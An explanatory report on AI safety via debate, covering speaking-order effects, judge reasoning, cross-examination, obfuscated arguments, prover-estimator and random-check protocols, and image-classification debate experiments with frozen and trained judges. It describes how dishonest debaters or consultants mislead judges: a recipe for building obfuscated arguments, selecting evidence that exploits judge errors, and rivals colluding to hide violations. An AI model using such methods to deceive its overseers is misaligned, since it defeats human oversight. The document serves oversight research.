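Having the last word is sometimes a large advantage, and Kovařík and Carey suggest using the size of that advantage to detect bad debates. An overseer can measure it without knowing the right answer by running the same debate in both orders. If the high and low estimates are far apart, at least one of them must be off by at least half the gap. In the example with the monitoring switch, the gap is almost 1, so the worst error is at least about 1/2.

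The test works in only one direction, because a debate can miss the truth even when order makes no difference. This happens in the example with *N* + 1 requirements, in parity with fair coins and in the log-odds example.

Speaking order matters in debates between language models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model as the judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage. The second debater can respond to everything the first has said in a round, and nobody can respond to the final speech. Simultaneous speeches avoid this, and they let the experimenter swap their order before showing them to the judge.

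Human judges may instead favor the debater who speaks first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, note that in legal cases an early hypothesis can dominate even when later evidence should change it. They asked 369 people to judge debates between language models about who committed the crime in a detective story, but their design can't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of the story.

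There were only four stories, and the speaking order in each never changed. The debater who accused the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so any difference in accuracy between the two pairs could come from the stories rather than the order. To measure the effect of order, someone would have to run each debate in both orders.

### Judges who notice what is missing

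Some of these failures happen only because the judge is naive. In the example with *N* + 1 requirements, a single unmet requirement would prove that the answer is no, so the opponent would reveal one if it existed. A judge who understands this can accept "yes" after one round in which the opponent reveals no unmet requirement.

The judge can apply the same reasoning to the log-odds. In the third round, the false side reveals something irrelevant, which suggests that it has run out of reasons. If so, the hidden features can only help the true side, and the full-information log-odds are at least −0.5. If the judge expects at least three more reasons of strength 0.2, it should already favour the true side.

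Suspicion helps the judge less against stalling, because when a problem goes unanswered, the judge can't tell whether no fix exists or the honest debater ran out of turns.

A judge who commits to a well-chosen rule can sometimes avoid all mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a version of their debate in which the broker may also reveal results that hurt its own case. The five checks are arranged in a circle. If the broker reveals a pass, the rival must show a failure on one of the next two checks to win. If the broker reveals a failure, the rival can also win by showing a failure on the check just before it. If both sides play perfectly, this rule gives the right verdict in all 32 patterns, even though the judge sees only two checks.

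Suppose an applicant passes checks 1, 3 and 4 and fails checks 2 and 5. The broker reveals the failure on check 2. The rival now needs a failure on check 1, 3 or 4, but the only failure left is on check 5, which the rival reveals. The judge has seen two failures and no passes, and correctly approves the loan. A naive judge would put the probability that the loan deserves approval at 1/8.

Under this rule, revealing the failure on check 2 amounts to claiming that checks 1, 3 and 4 are passes, and the rival can refute a false claim by revealing a single feature. (Debaters who can state such claims openly don't need the code.) Similar rules can handle parity when there are very few features, with each possible opening standing for one complete pattern. With ten features, though, there are only 20 possible openings for the 512 patterns with an odd total.

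The drawback is that the judge now relies on the rival. If the rival overlooks a failure or colludes with the broker, the judge may approve an applicant who failed every check. Three revealed passes would prove the loan deserves approval even if the rival were incompetent or corrupt.

Economic models in which opposed parties reveal everything usually don't tightly limit what each party can show. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), either party can prove the true state of the world at no cost, so whenever the judge would otherwise choose wrongly, the party that gains from the right choice can supply the proof. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) likewise finds that, under mild conditions, parties with exactly opposite interests reveal the truth in every equilibrium. But a debater with only two turns can't supply a proof that needs three features.

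A naive judge can also do well if the format lets each side show the right number of observations. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider a judge who averages whatever numbers it sees. Two advocates each control half of a large collection of observations. One fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and the other a low one. If they show equal numbers of observations, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the judge estimates 6.5.

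Suppose instead that each observation has its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds that observation. The upward advocate fills a fifth of its slots with 9s, and the downward advocate fills four fifths with 4s. The visible observations have the same mix as the whole collection, so the judge gets 5. Feature debate uses the first arrangement, because a side with two good reasons gets as many turns as a side with eleven. The second arrangement corrects the bias, but the judge in this example has to read half of all the evidence.

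*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion about juries in an older model of civil trials. Litigants pay to produce evidence, and the jury starts out biased and treats the evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores how the revealed features were selected but otherwise reasons perfectly, and actual judges may reason less well. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from random subsets of pixels, which makes it a naive judge of this kind. Before the network could be used with agents that choose the pixels, it had to be made more robust by combining three subnetworks and training it on pixels picked to mislead it.

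Liu and colleagues found that human judges also respond to style. Rewriting one side's speeches to include jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early anchoring claim moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

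## Can claims about hidden parts do what raw features cannot?

A debate over raw features fails on parity, because one hidden feature is enough to leave the answer at even odds. Parity becomes easy to judge once the debaters may also make claims about features the judge hasn't seen. Suppose the monitoring switch from the earlier example has a log of 1,024 lines, each recording a press or no press, and the judge wants to know whether the number of presses was odd or even.

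One debater, Alice, says the number of presses in the log was even and has to show her working. She pairs up the lines and states, for each pair, whether the number of presses in it is odd. She then pairs up the results and repeats this until one statement covers the whole log. That takes 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 statements. Each is the output of a *gate*, a step that turns two bits into one, and the gates together form a *circuit*. The other debater, Bob, names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or says there isn't one. The judge checks only the gate Bob names.

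Bob's answer takes ten bits, just enough to distinguish the 1,023 gates and "no error". The judge then reads three more bits: the gate's output and its two inputs. So the judge needs 13 bits to settle a question that would otherwise take all 1,024. *Debate is efficient with your time* calls this method *cross-examination*.

If Alice is lying, at least one gate must be wrong, though she can choose where to put the error. For example, a log of four lines with presses on the first three has an odd total, but Alice claims it's even. If she correctly states that the first pair is even and the second odd, her answer doesn't follow. If she says that both pairs are even, her answer follows, but her statement about the second pair doesn't match the log.

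The judge has read at most two lines of the log. The 13 bits are not a sufficient subset, because one correct gate is compatible with either answer. The judge can still accept Alice's answer when Bob's challenge fails, because Bob has read everything and would have named a real error if there were one. Alice has to commit to all 1,023 statements without knowing which one Bob will challenge, so he could expose any false one. But if Bob picked a gate at random, he would have only a 1 in 1,023 chance of finding a single error, and if he colluded with Alice, he would never report it.

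### How much the judge has to read

The *debate query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the case and the debate together, so that the debater with the right answer can always win. What the debaters write counts only if the judge reads it.

For parity, 13 bits is close to the minimum. If each bit the judge reads determines where to look next, a judge who reads *ℓ* bits can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^*ℓ* − 1 different places. If every one of *n* features can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so *ℓ* must be greater than log₂ *n*. For 1,024 features, the judge must read at least 11 bits. A judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong a third of the time, must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

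Cross-examination gives an upper limit of log₂(number of gates) + 3, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. This limit grows with the size of the circuit, and 20 is the lower limit for an input of a million bits. The paper nevertheless concludes that such an input requires only about 20 queries however complex the problem is.

A different method suits circuits with few layers. In the earlier safety review, each of ten requirements is met if any one of its ten documents is adequate. The debater who says that the system fails names a requirement, the opponent names a document that they say meets it, and the judge reads that document. The judge reads nine bits in all, with four to identify the requirement, four to identify the document, and one for whether the document is adequate. With raw features alone, a proof takes ten documents.

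Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) showed in *AI safety via debate* that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. It contains NP and all the problems of finding small sufficient subsets discussed earlier. Suppose a computation runs for 2^100 steps. Alice states what was in memory halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this for the half Bob picks. After 100 rounds, only one step remains, and the judge can check it.

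*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge doesn't have to read that whole debate. Alice can also write out the judge's own computation, and Bob can point to one step in it. The judge then reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Conversely, any question that a judge can decide by reading so few bits belongs to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input size, so the two classes are the same. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that certifying answers to PSPACE problems doesn't tell us how to train a model to find them, and argues that oversight research should focus on learning.

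### Debaters with limited computing power

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. A judge who reads only one step cannot make up for misjudging it, and real judges can misuse even a simple fact check. The debaters may also be unable to write out the judge's computation if the judge is a person or a large language model.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version that requires much less of the debaters and leaves some steps to human judgement. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and plans to collect the relevant studies, discard those with clear flaws and combine the rest statistically. Alice carries out the plan and records every step, including her prediction of what a human expert would say about each study. Bob points to one step, and the expert answers at most one question.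 An honest debater needs little more computing power than the plan requires.

The drawback is that Alice must write out every step in a form that a person can check. An AI system may have learned shortcuts from huge amounts of data that let it take 1,000 steps where a person would need a million. In a *recursive* debate, Alice instead writes out her own 1,000 steps, lets Bob challenge one, and then writes out only the 1,000 smaller steps behind it.

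*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Bob says that one function in Alice's program returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob challenges a step that calls a standard library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the program will run with a different version. The judge only has to check the version number and doesn't need to understand the program.

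Claims in ordinary language are harder to pin down than the outputs of gates. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. Dishonest debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers therefore let a debater question several copies of the opponent, who couldn't communicate with one another, and show the judge any contradictions. They called this cross-examination too. AI debaters are easy to copy. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

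### Errors that nobody can find

Recursive debate fails if Bob knows that Alice's argument contains an error but can't find it. Suppose *x* is the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ranges and states that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Bob can run a quick test showing that *x* is not prime, so he knows at least one of her statements is false. But he would have to factor *x* to find out which, and the widely used RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that quickly. If Bob picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and Alice wins.

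This is an *obfuscated argument*. Alice doesn't need to know where the error is either. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle this example, because a judge might learn that errors in a proof about primes are much easier to find than factors. But they found the same problem in debates between people, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

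In their recipe, the debater starts with the assigned answer and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, uses it to support the answer, and defends it in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains several false claims, which make it easy to support the wrong answer. Each claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and neither side knows which ones are false.

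The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano expanded partway already had about 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. Even at 99% confidence in each step, an argument that needs 100 independent steps to all be right has only a 37% chance of being right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors could make it wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

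### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, doesn't require Bob to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
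4. After the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides an error among ten further subclaims in the next round, his probability is off by only about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument that confuses both debaters.

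But Bob can use the same strategy against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives each subclaim a probability of 0.99, which is almost correct, but gives the conclusion a probability of 0. Alice can pick only one subclaim, and his error there is 0.01.

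An honest Alice therefore needs a *ρ-stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. If she can't find one, she loses even when she is right. The protocol is still safe, since instability doesn't help a false argument, but it can't certify the right answer. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem.)

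The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. The proof's bound on the computing power Bob might need includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. For 99 subclaims, this factor is more than 10^89.

### Checking subclaims at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. She lists 66 supporting papers. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, just over one in four, of picking a bad one. Ten independent picks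 would find one at least 94% of the time.

If Alice lists only 50 supporting papers, one false entry would overturn her majority. Bob would have a one in 50 chance of finding it by checking an entry at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the protocol, he can instead show that a single false entry would overturn her majority, and she loses immediately.

*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this idea to any way of combining subclaims. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them and right about the rest. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest possible total weight. Using weights with this total, Bob picks one subclaim at random, choosing each with a probability equal to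 its weight divided by *ρ*. If the conclusion is false, the subclaims that Alice got wrong form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*.

Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 for each paper is enough, and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9.

| What Alice claims | *ρ* | Chance that one pick exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, and a majority is needed | 3.9 | At least 26% |
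| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is needed | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 99 | At least 1% |
| An agent broke a rule, as one particular line of 99 shows | 1 | 100% |
| An agent broke no rule on any of 99 lines | 99 | At least 1% |

The last two rows show the same asymmetry as ordinary certificates. The first row shows the advantage of random checks. A certificate for a majority of 99 papers always takes 50 of them, but if Alice claims a comfortable majority, a judge can be fairly confident after checking a few at random.

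The protocol is recursive too. Alice divides the subclaim that Bob picked into further subclaims, and they repeat this for *d* levels, until the judge can check a subclaim directly. If the current claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim at each level. A single debate therefore has at least a 1/*ρ*^*d* chance of exposing a false answer. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so 191 debates would expose a false answer at least 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims per claim, the full argument would have 99³, or 970,299, claims at the lowest level.

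This calculation assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge wrongly rejected a true claim in 1% of checks, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 debates about 85% of the time. The overseer would then have to compare her loss rate to the judge's error rate instead of treating one loss as proof of a lie.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions. If *ρ* is at least 4 at every step of a three-level argument, and all the questions at the bottom are different, a judge who wants to be right 90% of the time must ask at least 52 questions. This holds even if an honest Bob helps and the judge can see the whole argument. With fewer questions, Alice could give false answers where the judge is unlikely to look. Cross-examination can work with a single human answer because this limit also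 counts Bob's questions. If Bob has already worked out what the judge would say about every claim, the judge has to check only one.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, which works only on average, the new protocol works for each individual question. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

Bob no longer needs to know anything about the case. He has to understand how the subclaims combine and pick one with the right probabilities, so an ordinary program could replace him. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent. They point out that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth, and that these conditions may not hold. In their method, a single AI system proves to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly. If the result would stay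 the same even with a fraction *ε* of the human answers wrong, the judge has to check a number of answers proportional to 1/*ε*, however many the computation uses. The method is secure against a prover with limited computing power. It requires an exact description of the computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds.

### Which real arguments can survive a few errors?

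Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable in fields that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law. If a drug works in two thirds of all studies, *ρ* is about 4, as in the example with the papers. Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. They suggest checking proofs with a program such as Lean and leaving only the less formal claims to debate.

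Software seems to fall in between. In prover-estimator debate, Alice could support her program with many overlapping tests, so that no single test matters much. This may establish that the program usually works, but hundreds of passed tests may provide very little evidence about whether it contains a hidden back door.

Chen and colleagues suggest making arguments more robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But redundancy doesn't help if all five share the same misconception, and it doesn't make a long chain of reasoning robust. If three people judge each of the 99 steps in a proof, a false step accounts for only three of the 297 judgements, so checking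 one judgement at random still finds that step only one time in 99.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched how a company might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant is safe. The sketch assumes that small errors in the inputs won't change the conclusions, but the institute didn't yet know how to support that assumption and left its evidence blank. The institute also warns that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, so each subclaim might be true by itself even though the conclusion doesn't follow. Random checks of individual subclaims wouldn't reveal this, and prover-estimator debate doesn't protect against it.

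For an agent's log, sensitivity depends on what the overseer asks. Suppose Alice says that none of 10,000 lines shows a violation. If the overseer asks whether the agent broke the rules on at least 1,000 lines, and Alice's answer is false, then at least 1,000 lines contain violations and a random check finds one at least a tenth of the time. If the overseer asks whether the agent ever broke a rule, there may be only one violation, and *ρ* is 10,000. But finding it may only require reading the log, which is much easier than factoring a large number. A capable opponent can read all 10,000 lines and point to the violation, so cross-examination can still work if the opponent recognises the violation and wants to report it.

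## What happens when a weak judge sees only four parts of an image?

Irving and colleagues reported the first experiment on AI debate in *AI safety via debate*, the 2018 paper that proposed the method. Two programs saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. Instead of making arguments, they revealed four or six of the image's pixels to a judge that saw nothing else.

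The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained on randomly chosen pixels and then left unchanged. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each named its digit, and then they took turns choosing pixels to reveal, which they could not alter. The judge compared only its scores for the two named digits. Before each move, a program tried out 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score the outcomes.

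Irving and colleagues ran a debate for each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. They also tried a harder version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge right on random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie named in advance | Honest debater wins, lie not named |
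|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Naming a digit in advance made lying much harder, because the liar could no longer switch to whichever digit best fit the revealed pixels. Most of the lies that still worked were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. The honest debater therefore couldn't refute the lie by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

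A comparison with random pixels can't show whether the judge needed a second debater, because a single consultant who chose the pixels might have helped just as much. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers first used consultancy as a baseline in a later experiment, with human debaters and written stories.

The judge had also learned only from random pixels, so it treated pixels chosen to mislead it as a fair sample. Irving and colleagues deliberately didn't train the judge together with the debaters, because that would have required the right answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

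Later work used image debates for other purposes. Kovařík and Carey mention that Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier in 2019. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) had two agents argue for different classes in order to explain what an existing classifier was doing.

### Four cells out of 36

A 2026 follow-up added both a consultant and judges trained on selected evidence. The researchers shrank each image, divided it into a grid of 36 cells and showed the judge four of them, setting the rest to zero. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each of which has ten classes.

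They also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so a rule that only adds up weighted pixels can do no better than guessing. The judge was a small network trained on random selections of four cells, and a separate reference network saw whole images.

| Images | Judge, four random cells | Judge, four ideal cells | Reference network, whole image |
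|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 67.4% | 69.6% |

(The reference network did better on whitened FashionMNIST than on the original, which is odd for a version meant to be harder. Whitening uses a different transformation for each class, so it may leave traces of the label in the image.)

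A program found the ideal cells by trying all 58,905 ways to choose four and keeping the choice that made the judge most confident of the reference network's answer. For nearly every image that the reference network gets right, then, some set of four cells also leads the judge to the right answer. Those cells needn't be a sufficient subset, though, because an image from another class might contain the same four.

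The program also knew which answer to support, whereas a consultant trying only to convince the judge can search the same 58,905 choices and argue for whichever class the judge would find most convincing. On whitened MNIST, a consultant who did this named the wrong class for 28% of the images. In each of those images, one set of four cells made the judge more confident in a wrong class than any set could make it in the right one. Almost all of those images also had four cells that would have led the judge to the right answer, but the consultant didn't reveal them because they would have made the judge less confident.

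### The agent's answer and the judge's verdict

The consultant, or the first debater, commits to a class before revealing anything, and the judge then classifies the image from the revealed cells. The researchers measured how often the committed class was right and how often the judge was right, and the two rates could differ widely. On whitened MNIST, the first debater in a four-turn debate committed to the right class 93.3% of the time, while the judge, looking at the four revealed cells, was right 75.8% of the time.

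The gap arises because the first debater sees the whole image and can work out which claim will hold up best against attack. The judge sees only four cells, two of which the opponent picked to make the claim look doubtful.

The researchers treat the committed answer as more important than the judge's verdict. Debate is mainly a way to train AI systems, and Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can answer without debating. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) also argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method and proposes scoring the agents instead. But an overseer who has to decide one case from the revealed features depends on the verdict, so both numbers matter.

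### Stronger agents against a frozen judge

The researchers used *quantilisers* to vary how strongly the agents optimised for persuading the judge. A quantiliser ranks its options, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of those at random. The agent picks at random from all the options when *q* is 1, and is strongest when *q* is small enough to leave only one option.

An agent that picks at random from the top fraction *q* of its options makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it would be under random choice from all of them. Suppose one selection of cells in a thousand would badly mislead the judge. An agent that picks from its top tenth will reveal such a selection at most 1% of the time, even if all the misleading selections rank at the top. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely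 safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible for the wrong thing may pick the rotten one.

Such limits rest on the intuition, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that reward hacking takes more optimisation than the intended behaviour does. The paper suggests they are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they make an agent worse at planning and acting in general. In the image experiment, though, limiting the consultant improved its answers.

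The consultant worked as follows.

1. For each of the ten classes, it found the *k* selections of four cells that made the judge most confident of that class.
2. It averaged the judge's confidence over those *k* selections and committed to the class with the highest average.
3. It revealed one of that class's *k* selections at random.

With *k* = 1, the consultant looks for the single most persuasive selection. With *k* = 58,905, it names the class that the judge favours on average over all possible selections. In the debates, the opponent tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first debater's class, and each side chooses at random among its best moves. The table gives the accuracy of the committed answers.

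| Images | Average over all selections | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Replacing the weakest consultant with the strongest lowered accuracy on all six collections, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Accuracy under debate stayed roughly flat, so with the strongest agents, debate beat consultancy by about 5 to 23 points. Someone who compared only the strongest agents would conclude that debate works very well.

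But debate hardly beat plain averaging. Even at the best strength for two equally strong debaters, it was ahead by less than one point on four of the six collections and by 2.9 points at most. Averaging works well because the selections, of four cells each, together cover all 36 cells of the image. On MNIST, it raises accuracy from 60.6% to 93.5% without anyone choosing evidence. As with the stability tests, a human judge couldn't do this, but an AI system with a model of the judge can work out the average.

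On five of the six collections, by contrast, the judge's accuracy rose at first as the consultant grew stronger and revealed clearer cells, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's mistakes. On whitened MNIST, accuracy peaked at 79.5% and fell to 72.0% with the strongest consultant. When each method used its best strength, consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than debate on four collections, and debate led by at most 1.2 points on the other two.

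Making only the opponent stronger generally made the first debater's answers slightly more accurate and the judge's verdicts less accurate. A stronger opponent discourages false claims but also leaves the judge with a more confusing set of cells.

### Judges trained on selected evidence

The theoretical case for debate assumes that the judge is limited only in computing power and understands that opposed parties chose the evidence. The frozen judge didn't understand this, so if debate helps it, the reason may not be the one the theory gives. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the cells that each arrangement produced. At every training step, the agents searched for their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then adjusted its verdict towards the true label. Anthropic (2023) had earlier worked on text debates in which the judge learns alongside the debaters.

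This kind of training needs the right answers, so it isn't a realistic way to oversee a system that knows more than its overseers. It was meant to show what a judge of this size can get from a debate once it has learned how debates work.

All arrangements had the same search budget of 1,296 sequences of cells per image. The researchers tried three scoring rules for debate:

- *Critic only*: the opponent names no class and just tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first debater's class.
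- *Early rival*: the opponent names a class right after the first debater does, and the score is the difference between the judge's confidence in the two classes.
- *Late rival*: the score is the same, but the opponent names a class only after all four cells are visible.

They also trained control judges, which received the four selected cells in shuffled order and so couldn't tell which agent had revealed each one. The table shows the judges' accuracy on MNIST. Some judges saw only the cells, and others also saw the classes the agents had named.

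| Arrangement | Cells only | Cells only, shuffled | Cells and named classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | 94.4% |
| Critic only, two turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 93.3% |
| Critic only, four turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Early rival, two turns | 58.4% | 57.9% | 94.0% |
| Early rival, four turns | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.3% |
| Late rival, two turns | 87.8% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| Late rival, four turns | 81.4% | 72.5% | 88.8% |

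No version of debate meaningfully beat consultancy. On whitened FashionMNIST, the best debate's committed answers were 0.8 points more accurate than the consultant's. In a later run on CIFAR-10, debate was about one point ahead, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

Training the judge made the biggest difference to consultancy. On whitened FashionMNIST, the strongest consultant was right 50.6% of the time against the frozen judge, but against a trained judge that saw the named class, the consultant was right 75.5% of the time. Some of this gain may be because the trained judge faced a less thorough search. But more search no longer seemed to reduce accuracy. In separate runs on the same images, a consultant that could try 1,296 selections was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.6% for one that could try 324.

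Two turns worked better than four almost everywhere, and the researchers found no clear explanation. Limited search may be part of the reason, since debaters in the four-turn version compared only six cells at each turn. Against the frozen judge, where the strongest debaters searched every possibility, four turns did about as well as two or slightly better.

### Knowing who revealed what

With a critic as opponent, judges that saw only the cells lost 5 points in two-turn debates and 12 in four-turn debates when the cells were shuffled. This fits the earlier point that to interpret evidence, a judge needs to know who selected it.

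But these judges didn't know which class the first debater was defending, and knowing which cells came from that debater may simply have helped them guess it. Shuffling made little difference to judges that could see the named classes, which supports this explanation, although the comparison isn't clean because those judges were different networks from the ones that saw only the cells.

Judges that saw the named class mostly learned to accept it. Their verdicts matched the first debater's answer so closely that the two accuracies were almost identical in every arrangement. A judge that accepted every claim would give the first debater no reason to tell the truth, but training penalized these judges for accepting false claims, so they learned not to accept claims when the cells showed they were false. The first debater then did best by naming a class the cells could support, which was usually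 the right one.

### When both debaters name the same class

Under the early-rival rule, judges that saw only the cells were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than the frozen judge was on random cells. The first debater's committed answers were still right 89% to 94% of the time.

When the first debater names a class that is bound to win, the opponent's best move is to name the same class. The judge is then equally confident in both debaters' answers whatever the cells show, so neither debater has any reason to reveal informative ones. As a result, the judge sees effectively random cells.

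Forcing the debaters to disagree would prevent this, and Irving and colleagues did so in 2018 by making one of them lie. Disagreement is easy to enforce when the answer is one of ten digits, but it's hard to tell whether two long answers to an open question really differ. The late-rival rule avoids this problem. The first debater has to make its class win on the visible cells, and the opponent looks for cells that will let any other class overtake it. Under this rule, the judge's accuracy recovered to 88% with two turns and 81% with four. The researchers recommend the rule for debates between language models but have not yet tested it there.

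### Adding symbols

Claims about hidden features can settle questions that raw features can't, so the researchers also let the agents send the judge one bit with each revealed cell, for four bits per image. The bits had no agreed meaning at first, but the judge and agents could develop one during training.

The bits made almost no difference. On whitened FashionMNIST, the first debater's answers in two-turn debates were right 72.0% of the time with the bits and 71.6% without them. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45.7% and 46.0%. The consultant did slightly worse with the bits on both datasets.

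The agents used the bits, and the judge responded to them. But between 70% and 87% of the information in the first debater's bits repeated the class that debater had named, which the judge could already see. At most 2% was further information about the true class.

Four meaningless bits are much weaker than the claims in a real debate, because the judge can hold a debater to a claim. Irving and colleagues made a game in which two people debate whether a photograph that the judge can't see shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. The honest debater might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green just above or below it. If a debater lies about a pixel's colour, the opponent can win by revealing that pixel, so an opponent who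 leaves it hidden is in effect accepting the statement. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

### What the opponent contributes

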